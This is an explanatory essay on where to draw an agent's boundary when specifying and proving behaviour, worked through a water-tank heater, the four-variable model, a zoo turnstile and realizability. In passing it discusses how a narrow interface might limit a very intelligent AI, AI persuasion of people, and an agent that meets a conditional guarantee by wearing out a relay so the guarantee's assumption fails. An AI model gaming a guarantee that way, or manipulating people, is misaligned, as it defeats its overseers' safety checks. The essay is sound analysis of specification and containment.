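# Where to draw the boundary of an agent: inputs and outputs versus physical consequences

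## Where an agent's inputs and outputs can be measured

An agent is a system that receives inputs from its surroundings and selects outputs in response. Computer scientists apply the word to robots, thermostats, trading programs and game players, and some extend it to animals and companies. An agent's boundary is the line between it and its surroundings, which its inputs and outputs cross. Where that line is drawn matters a good deal when a program controls physical equipment, but hardly matters in chess, where a move is the same in the program's memory and on the board. With physical equipment, the program sends a signal, a device responds roughly as it should, and the result depends on the signal, the device and whatever else is happening nearby. An engineer could count the signal, the device's response or the result as the agent's output.

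A proof about an agent needs a mathematical description of the agent's inputs and outputs, so anyone writing one has to decide where the agent's boundary lies. If the description ends at the agent's signals, the proof can be fairly short, but it covers only those signals. Extending the description to events in the world lets the proof cover what people care about, but requires assumptions about devices, physics and other people that may be false. The problem comes up in requirements engineering (the part of software engineering that deals with what a system should do), control theory (the study of feedback between a controller and a physical process) and agent foundations (theoretical research on what agents are). Some writers stop at the sensors and actuators, the devices that connect a program to the world, while others want the description to include physical consequences. Still others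 treat the boundary as the modeller's choice or hope to find it in the system's dynamics.

### From the world to the program and back

A program that heats a tank of water illustrates the choices of where to measure an agent's inputs and outputs. The tank holds 100 kg of water and a 2 kW electric heater. Every 60 seconds the program reads a temperature sensor that is accurate to 1 °C. If the reading is below 58 °C, the program commands heat for the next 60 seconds; otherwise it commands no heat. The command goes to a relay, an electrically operated switch that connects the heater to its power supply or disconnects it. The water must never exceed 60 °C.

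The sensor turns the water's temperature into a number in the computer's memory. The program turns that number into a command, and the relay and heater turn the command into a flow of heat. The heat, together with everything else that acts on the tank, gives the water a new temperature, which the sensor reads a minute later. Each stage of this loop is a possible measurement point, a place where somebody could record the agent's inputs or outputs. The input could be measured as the water's temperature or the sensor's reading, and the output as the command, the heater's power or the water's new temperature.

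In *Agents and Environments*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth divide an agent into a controller and a body, which puts a boundary partway along this path. The body contains sensors, which convert stimuli from the environment into percepts, and actuators, which convert commands into actions. The controller only receives percepts and sends commands. In the tank, the program is the controller, and the sensor, relay and heater make up the body.

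Their example of the gap between a command and an action is a household agent that buys toilet paper. Each day it checks the online price and the amount in stock, then decides how many rolls to order. If it issues a command to buy 12 rolls at $2.10, the household may still not get them, because the message may fail to arrive, the shop may have run out, or the price may change before the purchase. The command records what the controller decided, and the purchase is a separate event with its own causes. Robots show the same gap in a more continuous form. A robot commanded to travel east at 1 metre per second will go approximately east at approximately that speed, because it has momentum and its motors are imperfect.

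Commands also come at different levels. One controller sets the voltage of a motor, and another issues "go to room 103". The second command names a result, but the controller still outputs only a symbol, and the robot can fail to arrive for any number of reasons. The output of such a controller should therefore be measured where the command leaves it, not at the result.

The body can also act without going through the controller. Poole and Mackworth mention a robot's stop button and human reflexes. The equivalent in the tank would be a thermal fuse that cuts the current when the heater gets too hot. If the fuse blew, that would explain the cold water better than anything in a log of the program's commands, but even a complete log would not record it.

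### An agent relative to an interface

Proving anything about the controller requires a mathematical definition of it, which Poole and Mackworth give in terms of records over time. The agent's history at time t consists of its percepts up to and including t and its commands before t. A transduction is a function from that history to the command at t, and a controller is an implementation of a transduction. For example, the household agent might buy four dozen rolls if the stock is below five dozen and the price is under 90% of its average over the last 20 days, buy one dozen if the stock is below a dozen, and otherwise buy none. Its controller needs some memory of past prices, while the tank program needs no memory because its command depends only on the latest reading.

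A more abstract version comes from Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a paper on how far agents influence, and come under the influence of, what they observe. They begin with the interface, which they define as a pair of finite sets (A, O), each with at least two members. The members of A are the possible actions and the members of O the possible observations. A history is a sequence in which actions and observations alternate. An agent relative to the interface (A, O) is then a function

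λ : histories that end in an observation → Δ(A),

where Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over A. Given everything that has passed across the interface so far, λ gives a probability for each action that could come next. An environment relative to the same interface is the counterpart: a function from histories that end in an action to distributions over O.

For the tank, O might be the set of readings from 0.0 to 100.0 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, and A the set containing "heat" and "no heat". After any history whose last reading is 58.0 °C or more, λ assigns probability 1 to "no heat".

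The words "relative to" matter because the definition doesn't tie the two sets to a particular place on the path. A could instead be "relay closed" and "relay open". The agent would then consist of the program and the relay together, and if the relay sometimes sticks, λ would be probabilistic even though the program alone is deterministic. A could also be the set of possible water temperatures, rounded to keep it finite. The agent would then include the tank, and λ would have to give a probability for each temperature based on past readings alone. That probability would have to account for the chance that a person opens the drain valve, which hardly anyone could estimate. The definition would still apply, but nobody could write down λ by inspecting the program.

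Abel and colleagues also point out that swapping the sets A and O turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The formalism alone therefore does not determine that the program is the agent and the tank is its surroundings, so whoever sets up the interface has to decide.

### Requirements, specifications and what connects them

Four terms from software engineering keep the rest of the subject in order, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

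A requirement is a statement of what should be true in the world, for example that the water never exceeds 60 °C. A specification is a statement of what the agent must do in terms of its interface, for example that the program never commands heat unless its latest reading is below 58 °C. A domain assumption is a statement about the world, the sensors or the actuators that is needed to get from the specification to the requirement, for example that the sensor is accurate to 1 °C. The requirement follows from the specification and the domain assumptions together, and usually from neither alone. Verification means showing, by proof or by an exhaustive check, that a system meets a written statement about it.

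Showing that the requirement is met involves three jobs, which fall to different people and can fail separately. The first is to show that the program meets its specification, which requires reading the code and knowing the computer that runs it. The second is to show that the specification and the assumptions together imply the requirement, which for the tank is arithmetic. The third is to find out whether the assumptions are true, which requires inspecting the tank.

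The distinction owes much to Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who wrote "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" in 1997. According to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page for students, they use "machine" for the computer-based device that a project will build and "environment" for the part of the real world relevant to the project. They use "designation" for the informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the environment. "T is the temperature of the water in degrees Celsius" is a designation, but a slightly imprecise one, because water near the heater is warmer than water at the far wall. A proof about T can't correct a poor designation, because it takes the meaning of T as given.

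### The four-variable model

Engineers had a precise way of laying out the whole path well before the recent work on agents. The FAA, the United States aviation regulator, traces it in a survey of requirements methods to the specification of the software for a Navy attack aircraft, the A-7E. The standard statement is by Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, and it uses four groups of quantities:

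- m, the monitored quantities, which the user wants the system to measure;
- i, the inputs, which are the values in the computer's input registers;
- o, the outputs, which are the values in its output registers;
- c, the controlled quantities, whose values the system is there to control.

Each letter stands for values over time, so m is the water's complete temperature curve, not its temperature at one moment. In the FAA's aircraft example, the outer quantity is the true altitude, which is monitored, and the inner quantity is the corresponding input, a word of data on the aircraft's electronic bus. The tank has very few monitored and controlled quantities, while the specification for the avionics of the C-130J transport aircraft had more than 1600.

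Five relations connect the four groups. A relation here is just a set of permitted pairs.

- IN(m, i) holds when the sensors could deliver the inputs i while the monitored quantities follow m. For the tank: every reading lies within 1 °C of the water's temperature at that moment.
- SOF(i, o) holds when the software could produce the outputs o from the inputs i. For the tank: a heat command follows only a reading below 58 °C.
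- OUT(o, c) holds when the output devices, in working order, could turn o into c. For the tank: the heater draws at most 2 kW during a heat command and nothing otherwise.
- NAT(m, c) holds when nature and the equipment already in place allow m and c to occur together. For the tank: 100 kg of water warms in proportion to the heat it receives, and it receives heat only from the heater.
- REQ(m, c) holds when the system ought to allow c, given m. For the tank: the temperature stays at or below 60 °C.

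Most of these are relations rather than functions because they have to allow for imprecision. A sensor with an error of 1 °C can give many readings for one temperature, and IN has to pair that temperature with all of them. SOF is a function if the program is deterministic.

The system measures the water's temperature and is also meant to control it. Parnas and Madey allow for this by including the quantity in both m and c, with a constraint in NAT that the two copies are equal. The tank's controlled quantities are therefore the heater's power and the water's temperature.

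The software is acceptable if, for every m, i, o and c,

IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c).

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The formula means that the requirement must permit every course of events that the sensors, the program, the actuators and nature could together produce. Proving that the water stays below its limit requires proving this implication, so it is the proof obligation. Those who write the requirements document must describe IN, OUT, NAT and REQ, while the software designers determine SOF and carry out the proof.

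An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so, as Parnas and Madey point out, any behaviour of the software counts as acceptable if the sensor is broken and IN does not hold. The same goes for OUT and NAT. This is a reasonable rule about responsibility, since nobody can expect a program to control a heater through a dead relay, but people want more than this from equipment. Parnas and Madey therefore propose adding "fail-soft" versions of the obligation, with weaker assumptions and a weaker requirement. The tank's designers might add one for a worn sensor, requiring that the water still not exceed 64 °C if the readings are accurate only to 5 °C. The program that heats below 58 °C already meets this requirement, because a reading below 58 °C then means the water is below 63 °C, and a minute of heating adds about 0.3 °C.

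Parnas and Madey also check the requirement itself for what they call feasibility. For every physically possible course of the monitored quantities, there must be some course of the controlled quantities that is also physically possible and that REQ allows. A tank that starts at 70 °C fails this check because a heater cannot cool water, so NAT has to include an assumption about the starting temperature. Taken literally, though, the check also fails for a tank that starts cold. Leaving the heater on for hours could bring the water to 70 °C, but REQ rules out every course of the controlled quantities that would do so. The condition seems to suit quantities that the system does not affect, such as the weather, better than a quantity that the system itself changes.

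Engineers give different advice about how far from the device the controlled quantity should lie. Parnas and Madey concede that a system often cannot measure or control exactly what its users care about, but they think documents are usually clearest when written in terms of the users' quantities anyway. *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (Lempia and Miller, 2009), written for the FAA, recommends staying closer to the device. Its example is the thermostat of an incubator for newborn infants. The air temperature is a monitored quantity but not a controlled one, because the thermostat affects it only indirectly, through the heat source. The controlled quantity is the heat control, the command that turns the heat source on or off. The infant's safety and comfort appear one level up, as a goal of the system. In the handbook, goals are informal statements and are not meant to be verified.

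For the water tank, this advice would replace "the water never exceeds 60 °C" with something like "the heater stays off for the next minute if the water is at 59.7 °C or above". The thermostat's maker can be held to that. But the 59.7 comes from subtracting the 0.29 °C that one minute of heating adds, and 0.29 is right only for 100 kg of water. The mass of the water doesn't appear in the new requirement, so a later reader can't tell from it where 59.7 came from. Lempia and Miller do ask engineers to record a rationale for such values, so a well-kept document would still include the 100 kg, but as a comment rather than a premise that a proof has to use.

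### The proof for the tank

The proof is short if the temperature is kept as a controlled quantity. Heating one kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.19 kJ. A 2 kW heater delivers at most 120 kJ in 60 seconds. Spread through 100 kg of water, that heat raises the temperature by at most 120 / (100 × 4.19), or about 0.29 °C.

Suppose the water is below 59.3 °C when the program samples the sensor. If the reading is below 58 °C, the true temperature is below 59 °C, because the sensor is off by at most 1 °C. Even if the program commands heat, the water stays below 59 + 0.29 = 59.29 °C for the next minute. If the reading is 58 °C or more, the program commands no heat, the relay opens, and the temperature cannot rise because nothing else warms the tank. Either way, the water is below 59.3 °C throughout the minute and at the next sample, where the same reasoning applies. So a tank that starts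 below 59.3 °C stays below 59.3 °C, which is more than 0.7 °C under the limit.

The proof uses only one fact about the program, which is that it never commands heat after a reading of 58 °C or more. The sensor's accuracy comes from IN, the working relay and the 2 kW ceiling from OUT, and the mass of water, the absence of another heat source and the safe starting temperature from NAT. The proof also assumes that the tank has one temperature throughout and that the heater passes on its heat at once. Any of these assumptions could fail on an ordinary day. If the relay stuck closed just as the water reached 59.3 °C, the water would pass 60 °C in about two and a half minutes.

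The calculation can also run backwards. The FAA's account of the model notes that NAT, REQ, IN and OUT between them already bound what the software may do, before anyone has designed it. For the tank, a rule of the form "heat only below some reading" is safe as long as the reading, plus 1 °C of sensor error, plus 0.29 °C of heating, does not exceed 60 °C. That puts the highest safe threshold at about 58.7 °C. The designers chose 58 and kept the difference as a margin. (A program that never heats at all would pass too. The requirement is a safety limit, and anyone who wants hot water needs another requirement to go with it.)

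### The same program with less water

Suppose a plumber drains the tank to 20 kg and leaves the power on. The program, sensor and relay are unchanged, but 120 kJ raises the temperature of 20 kg of water by about 1.43 °C. If the water is at 58.9 °C and the sensor reads 57.9 °C, which is within its stated accuracy, the program commands heat, as its specification allows, and a minute later the water is at 60.3 °C.

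In the four-variable model, IN, SOF and OUT still hold, but REQ does not. The proof is correct, but it no longer applies to this tank because NAT included the premise that the tank holds 100 kg, which has become false. The program still counts as acceptable software under the formula. Two people who agree about every physical fact will judge the result differently if one measures the agent's output at the command and the other measures it at the water. The first will say that the agent did what it should and that the plumber, or whoever wrote down 100 kg, is at fault, while the second will say that the heating system broke its limit.

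One minute of heating adds less than 1 °C as long as the tank holds about 29 kg or more, so the premise "at least 29 kg" would have met the requirement as well as "100 kg" and been more useful to the plumber. If the tank has to work with 20 kg, there are several ways to restore the proof. The program could use a threshold of 57.5 °C, which changes SOF but not the interface. It could sample every 40 seconds, which limits the rise between samples to just under 1 °C. An installer could add a float switch that disconnects the heater when the level is low. This changes OUT but requires no change to the program. The installer could instead add a level sensor, which gives the program a second input and so enlarges both the interface and the class of functions that the agent could be.

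### Eight variables

The mass of the water had to go somewhere, and in the four-variable model it went into NAT, along with the physics of heat and the absence of other heaters. A later extension gives such facts more room. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, a report on producing evidence for the certification of safety-critical software, keep the four variables of Parnas and Madey and add four more. Pose is the state of the plant, the physical thing under control, and covers such quantities as position and temperature. Environment covers the wider world around the plant. Command and Display are what a human operator enters and what the operator sees. (Command in this model means the operator's instruction. The signal from program to actuator, which Poole and Mackworth call a command, is here the Output.)

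Their claim for a whole system has the same shape as before, with more premises on the left:

WorldModel ∧ PlantModel ∧ SensorAccuracy ∧ ActuatorResponse ∧ ControllerOutput ∧ OperatorModel ⇒ Requirement.

SensorAccuracy and ActuatorResponse correspond to IN and OUT, and ControllerOutput to SOF. NAT splits into a model of the plant and a model of the world. Both are small world models, meaning mathematical descriptions of how the surroundings respond. The requirement now relates Command, Environment, Pose and Display, the four variables visible from outside. It mentions none of the original four (Monitored, Input, Output and Controlled), which have become internal links in the argument. For the tank, Controlled would be the heater's power, and the limit of 60 °C would apply to Pose. The energy calculation would belong to PlantModel. The plumber at the drain valve would belong to WorldModel,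 because OperatorModel covers only the link between what the display shows and what the operator enters.

Shankar and colleagues work through a room thermostat that is a close relative of the tank. It should keep the room between a temperature Low and a temperature High, and it switches the heater on when the sensed temperature falls below Low + Δ and off when it rises above High − Δ. The sensor has an error of at most ε, the room warms or cools by at most ρ degrees per second, and up to τ seconds pass between a change of temperature and the heater's response. The safety margin Δ has to absorb both the sensor's error and whatever the temperature does during the delay, so the condition is

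Δ ≥ ε + ρτ.

(The report prints this inequality in the opposite direction, but its assumptions support the version given here.) The same inequality applies to the tank, whose margin is the 2 °C between the threshold of 58 °C and the limit of 60 °C. With 100 kg of water, ε + ρτ is 1 + 0.29 = 1.29 °C, so the margin is large enough. With 20 kg, the sum rises to 1 + 1.43 = 2.43 °C, which exceeds the margin.

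The delay τ has causes that are easy to overlook in a program of a few lines. In the thermostat, a thermometer samples ten times a second, a message takes up to a tenth of a second to arrive, and the control program runs twice a second, so the heater can take up to 0.7 seconds to respond. Claims about the controller's behaviour therefore have to be derived from the timing of the software's parts and from contracts, which specify what each part guarantees if its inputs are as expected. A claim about commands is narrower than a claim about water, but it also rests on assumptions. In the first phase of their project, Shankar and colleagues concentrated on the ControllerOutput premise, so their tools dealt mostly with one term of the implication, and they still needed models of the world, plant and operator.

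The thermostat also can't always keep the temperature within range at the start. If the room is already above High when someone switches the thermostat on, the heater can't cool it, and if the room is below Low, it needs time to warm up. Shankar and colleagues therefore defend the property that the temperature stays within its range once it has had time to get there. This is weaker than the obvious requirement that the temperature always stay within range, and the difference came to light only because the requirement referred to the room and not to the heater switch.

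In the tank example, each time the point of measurement moves further out from the program's own registers, the conclusion gets closer to what the owner wants but depends on more assumptions.

| Inputs measured at | Outputs measured at | What is proved | What is assumed, besides the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading (i) | Command (o) | No heat command follows a reading of 58 °C or more | The computer runs the program as written and on time |
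| Water temperature (m) | Command (o) | No heat command follows a sample taken when the water is at 59 °C or more | The sensor is accurate to 1 °C |
| Water temperature (m) | Heater power (part of c) | The heater draws no power in a minute that begins with the water at 59 °C or more | The relay works, and the heater has no other supply |
| Water temperature (m) | Water temperature (part of c) | The water stays below 59.3 °C | The tank holds 100 kg at an even temperature; the heater gives at most 2 kW and passes its heat on at once; nothing else heats the water; it starts below 59.3 °C |

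## The case for stopping at sensors and actuators

Many engineers and computer scientists would end the specification at the first row of that table, where readings come in and commands go out. They think a specification should require only what the agent can do by itself, and a program that switches a heater can only issue commands. Someone who knows the tank would then judge separately whether those commands keep the water safe.

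The view rests on four arguments. An agent determines its commands but not their effects. Anyone can record and check what crosses the interface. A breach of the specification is always the agent's doing. A proof about commands stays valid when the environment changes.

### The limit of the agent's control

The argument from control is best known from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This puts the boundary inside a robot's casing. The robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware usually fall outside the agent, as do the muscles, skeleton and sense organs of a person or animal. A program can choose a motor's voltage but, as with Poole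 and Mackworth's robot, cannot choose exactly what the machine then does.

The boundary in this sense marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, though the agent may know about much that lies beyond it. A heating program with a perfect model of 100 kg of water would still output only "heat" or "no heat". Sutton and Barto also place the reward in the environment, even when a robot's own hardware computes it, because the reward defines the agent's task and an agent that could set its reward at will would have no task.

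Taken strictly, "absolute control" would push the boundary further in than anyone wants. A program doesn't have absolute control even over its output register, since a power cut or a faulty memory chip can change the value there. The rule needs some tolerance, and in practice people treat something as the agent's own if it follows the agent's choices so reliably that they can ignore the exceptions. Sutton and Barto's examples fit this looser reading for both low-level and high-level commands. One agent directly sets the voltages of a robot arm's motors. Another runs a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes useful chemicals, by sending target temperatures and stirring rates to simpler controllers. Sutton and Barto accept that different purposes call for different boundaries, and a designer has to choose the agent's actions before their rule can be used to determine what lies outside it.

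### A turnstile at a zoo

Requirements engineers drew much the same boundary by asking what a customer can sensibly tell a programmer to build. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, and from there it rotates by itself and nudges the visitor in. A small computer can lock and unlock the barrier.

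Five kinds of event matter here: Push, Enter, Coin, Lock and Unlock. All except Enter are shared, meaning that they occur both in the turnstile and in the computer wired to it. The computer receives no signal when a visitor gets in. Visitors control Push and Coin, which never happen without a visitor, and the computer controls Lock and Unlock. Jackson and Zave hold that only one side controls an event, even if the event is shared. If both sides could start what looks like the same event, Jackson and Zave would describe it as two events.

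A specification, in their account, has to meet at least these rules:

- it mentions only phenomena that the machine shares with its environment;
- it constrains only phenomena that the machine controls;
- it states its constraints in terms of the past, so that the machine can tell from what has already happened whether it may act.

The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. As a specification this fails at once, because the computer cannot detect an Enter event. Nor can the computer make people put in coins. It can lock the barrier, though, and locking helps because of two facts about the turnstile: nobody enters without first pushing, and nobody can push a locked barrier. A workable specification might therefore tell the machine to keep the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes so far equals the number of coins so far. Then

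entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The turnstile's mechanism guarantees the first inequality, and the machine guarantees the second by locking the turnstile. The lock also has to close before the next visitor can push, so a full version needs a time limit. The programmer gets a specification that refers only to signals, although the customer's requirement is still about visitors.

In the tank example, the program and the environment share the sensor reading, which the environment controls, and the command, which the program controls. They don't share the water's temperature. "Never command heat at a reading of 58 °C or above" meets all three rules.

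### Realizability

Computer scientists have an exact test for whether an agent can meet a specification by its own efforts. A specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does. A strategy σ is a function from input histories to outputs, so the output at step t is

oₜ = σ(i₀, i₁, …, iₜ).

Let φ be the specification, understood as the set of permitted endless sequences of inputs and outputs. Then φ is realizable if

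∃σ ∀(i₀, i₁, i₂, …): the sequence (i₀, o₀), (i₁, o₁), (i₂, o₂), … belongs to φ.

The sign ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Their order matters because a single strategy has to work for every sequence of inputs. The reverse order would require only that each complete sequence of inputs have some matching sequence of outputs, which is enough for an agent that can see the future. For example, under the specification "command heat now if, and only if, the reading an hour from now will be below 58 °C", every complete record of readings has a matching record of commands. But no strategy can reliably produce that match, because the program must act an hour before the reading arrives. This is why Jackson and Zave insist that a specification depend only on the past.

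The rule against heating at 58 °C or above passes the test. The strategy is to command heat only if the latest reading is below 58 °C. This satisfies the rule for every sequence of readings, including nonsense from a broken sensor.

"The water stays below 60 °C" fails the test. The statement describes the water rather than the interface, so suppose that the program has a perfect sensor and its inputs are the true water temperatures. The test lets the environment supply any inputs, including a sequence that begins at 61 °C or jumps from 40 °C to 70 °C in a minute, and no choice of commands rules those out. The statement, φ, becomes realizable only as a conditional, A ⇒ φ, where A collects the assumptions of the earlier tank proof, including a working relay. The strategy then has to keep the water below 60 °C only in the cases that A allows, which the tank program does.

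If the agent can make A false, it can satisfy a conditional of this kind without achieving φ. Suppose the relay wears out after 100,000 operations and then welds itself shut. A program that switched it every minute would wear it out in about ten weeks. From then on "the relay works" is false, so A is false, and A ⇒ φ holds however hot the water gets. One remedy is to limit how often the program may switch the relay, which is again a rule about commands.

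### Records, blame and reuse

Anyone can check a specification written at the interface using only a log of readings and commands. The tank program produces 1,440 pairs a day, and a few lines of code can search them for a heat command paired with a reading of 58 °C or more. Two inspectors with the same log will get the same answer. The log can't always show whether the water stayed below 60 °C, because a reading of 59.5 °C from a sensor accurate to within 1 °C is consistent with water at either 58.5 °C or 60.5 °C.

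If the specification is realizable, any violation in the log is the agent's fault. The agent's position is secure if it still has a strategy that satisfies the specification whatever happens next. Under a realizable specification, the agent starts in a secure position, and the environment can never move it out of one, because the strategy already covers every possible input. So if a violation occurs at a definite step, one of the agent's own outputs must have taken it out of its last secure position. For the tank, that output is the forbidden heat command itself. The argument fails for unrealizable specifications, since the water could reach 61 °C even if every command was correct.

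Blaming an output in this way doesn't identify a responsible person or show whether the specification was any good. In the case of the drained tank, the log would have shown that the program was not at fault.

The clean log also illustrates the argument from reuse. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as enough information to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". If building the machine takes no such knowledge, neither does proving that it meets its specification, so no change in the environment can overturn the proof. A manufacturer that sells the heating program for forty kinds of tank needs one proof about the program and forty short calculations about water. If a single proof covered both the program and the water temperature, the manufacturer would have to check which parts of it still held for each new tank.

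According to *Engineering and Software Engineering*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra went further in 1989, arguing that a formal specification could and should separate software from the world it deals with. The essay argues against this using the example of a radiotherapy system, whose developers have to care about how staff position and restrain the patient as well as about the software's signals. Dijkstra's separation works for the tank because someone can calculate what happens outside the software. No one can do a comparable calculation for a frightened patient, and a proof that holds however the patient moves does not cover what happens to the patient.

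### Two faces of the same relay

"Stop at the actuators" is ambiguous because an actuator has an input side and an output side. A relay, for example, has a coil, which receives the program's signal, and contacts, which carry the heater's current. The agent's output could be the digital signal at the coil or the physical action of the contacts.

Jackson and Zave's turnstile example has the same ambiguity. They treat the computer's Lock signal and its arrival at the barrier as one event because the delay in the wire is negligible. If the delay mattered, they would count the wire as part of the environment, and the shared event would be at the computer's end. Sutton and Barto's rule would also put the boundary there, since a program can't arbitrarily change what a worn relay does.

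If the relay sticks closed, the program can read 58.4 °C and command "no heat" while the heater keeps running. If the agent's output is the signal, the agent has met its specification, and whoever made, fitted or should have replaced the relay is responsible for the heat. If the output is the state of the contacts, the agent consists of the program and the relay. It has then broken its specification, which requires the contacts to be open whenever the reading is 58 °C or above, and the firm that sold the unit is responsible for both parts. A programmer who has never seen the relay will prefer to measure output at the signal. Someone who bought the thermostat as a complete unit will probably prefer the contacts, because they can't tell which part failed.

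The input also has a digital side and a physical side. If the sensor drifts until it reads 3 °C low, a program that heats at a reading of 57 °C works correctly on the digital side, but on the physical side the unit has heated water that was already at 60 °C.

Moving the boundary to the contacts also changes what hardware is needed. If the only relay may stick, no program can guarantee that the contacts open, so the original hardware can no longer meet the specification. With two relays in series, the current stops when either one opens, and the guarantee fails only if both stick at once. An engineer whose specification covers only the signal might never be asked to add the second relay.

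### What the proofs about Perseverance covered

Engineers used a formal verification tool called PropCheck on part of the landing system for NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in 2021. Dickson's 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses this case to argue against proposals for mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do in the physical world. According to Dickson, PropCheck guaranteed that the onboard software would not fail because of flaws in its own design. It guaranteed nothing about the descent or the mission, and did not even rule out the software failing because of a short circuit or a defective transistor.

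Dickson adds that about half of all missions to Mars have failed, and that one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the total failure risk to software and programming errors. On those numbers, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. These are averages over decades of missions, so they are a poor estimate for Perseverance, but they give an idea of how much can go wrong beyond the interface.

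The word "software" needs correcting, because Dickson's source is mostly about a chip. The source, Hupcey and Campbell's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars*, describes the lander's terrain navigation system, which compared live camera images with stored ones and could steer the craft if they didn't match. The chip in this system is a field-programmable gate array, whose circuits engineers configure for a particular job. PropCheck, a tool sold by Campbell's employer, Siemens EDA, searched the states that the digital design could reach, and Hupcey and Campbell call the verified design free of bugs "in all legal input scenarios". That claim depends on an assumption about what the camera and the other sensors might send. The correction, if anything, strengthens Dickson's point, because the proof covered only the logic of the navigation electronics.

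Even there the engineers had to deal with physics, because different parts of the chip ran on different clocks. If a register samples a signal from another part just as the signal is changing, it can hang between 0 and 1 and then settle on an unpredictable value. The engineers used another Siemens tool to find signals that crossed between clocks, and added circuits to stop the unpredictable values from spreading. A proof that treats every register as holding a 0 or a 1 relies on this kind of work.

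Someone who favours stopping at the interface can accept everything Dickson says about Perseverance. The engineers proved what they could state exactly and left the parachutes to other methods. Dickson concludes more broadly that the strongest guarantees available about physical behaviour will concern rough approximations of it over short periods. Advocates of world models dispute this. Hatfield-Dodds draws a similar line in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he broadly welcomes formally verified software but considers proofs about biology far beyond the state of the art.

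Another of Dickson's objections is a more serious problem for the interface view. A proof describes a machine, and somebody still has to establish that the physical machine matches the description, down to its wiring. A user of an internet chatbot can't establish this, because they can't tell which system is at the other end of the connection. "The computer runs the program as written" is the mildest assumption in the table for the owner of a water tank, but it is a large assumption when somebody else owns the computer.

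### What a narrow interface can and cannot limit

A description that stops at the interface still allows some conclusions about the world, because the size of the interface limits what any agent behind it can learn or bring about. The limits come from information theory, which measures information in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A noisy channel with bandwidth B and signal-to-noise ratio S/N can carry at most

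C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second, its channel capacity. A second result, the data processing inequality, covers what happens after the signal arrives. Let X be the true state of the world, Y the sensor's reading and Z an estimate that the agent computes from the reading alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X. However clever the computation, it can't recover what the sensor lost.

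*Interface bound agents #3*, a blog post by billjackson7, applies both results to the question of whether a narrow interface would hold back even a very intelligent AI. Audio sampled f times a second can reproduce frequencies only up to f/2. At 100 samples a second the limit is 50 hertz, so speech, which lies at roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, is lost, while 8,000 samples a second are enough to understand a telephone call. The tank program's interface is far narrower. A reading with 1,001 possible values carries just under 10 bits and a command carries one, so the program receives at most 10 bits a minute and sends at most one.

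For outputs, the post describes a robot that has to arrange ten objects on an 8 by 8 grid. Each object needs three bits for its row and three for its column, so the robot must output 60 bits. At one bit a second, this takes at least 60 seconds. If vibration shifts the objects off their squares within about ten seconds, the robot can never get them all into place, however intelligent it is.

The figure of 60 bits includes layouts in which objects share a square. If they can't share, it drops to about 59 bits, and if the objects are also interchangeable, to about 37. More importantly, the figure assumes that nothing on the far side of the channel already stores the target layout. If the arm's electronics contain a routine for one particular arrangement, a single bit can start it. So k bits limit the number of different outcomes an agent can choose among to at most 2ᵏ.

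The amount of information in an agent's outputs does not limit how large their physical consequences are. One bit is enough to open the gates of a dam or set off a fire alarm that empties a building. A program that controls a water tank and always commands "heat" conveys no information, since every command is predictable, but it will still heat 100 kg of water from 20 °C to 60 °C in about two hours and twenty minutes.

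The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit for control with feedback that leaves the same gap. They measure success by the drop in entropy, which is the uncertainty, in bits, about the state of the controlled system. Their result is

ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(without feedback) + I(X; C),

where the first term on the right is the largest drop that any control without feedback can achieve, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller C has about the system's initial state X. Information buys at most one bit of extra order per bit. But the drop without feedback can be large by itself. If somebody switches off a row of heated tanks, they all end up at room temperature whatever their temperatures were before, and nobody has had to measure anything.

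The same gap affects an argument about persuasion that billjackson7 sketches. A conversation carries a few hundred bits a second each way, while a person's state of mind keeps changing over minutes or hours, so billjackson7 considers near-hypnotic persuasion by an AI unlikely. The low bit rate does make it hard to steer somebody precisely among many possible actions. It is less reassuring about a single common action, such as clicking a link, because selecting that action takes few bits.

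### Limits built into the equipment

If bits don't limit the size of an effect, something physical has to. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) proposes safety bounds that equipment enforces whatever state the software is in. Young argues that the usual approach, which specifies correct behaviour through software, data and rules, has limits in principle. Even simplified versions of the problem of having a system check the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, Young argues, so nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. And any specification of an outside concept as ambiguous as "harm" is bound to be incomplete.

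The first of these points concerns the worst case. The tank program makes one comparison a minute, and anyone can check the program by reading its code. The second point is more relevant to the difficulty here, because "harm" is outside the interface, as the water's temperature is, but has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike temperature.

A smaller heater could physically limit the tank's temperature. Suppose the tank loses 10 watts for every degree it is warmer than the room. In a room at 20 °C, a 380-watt heater can then raise the water to at most 58 °C, since at that temperature the tank loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. This limit holds for every possible function from readings to commands, so we can prove it without knowing anything about the program. The drawback is that cold water would take about 18 hours to reach 50 °C. The limit also rises with the room's temperature,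 so on a summer day at 25 °C the same heater could bring the water to 63 °C.

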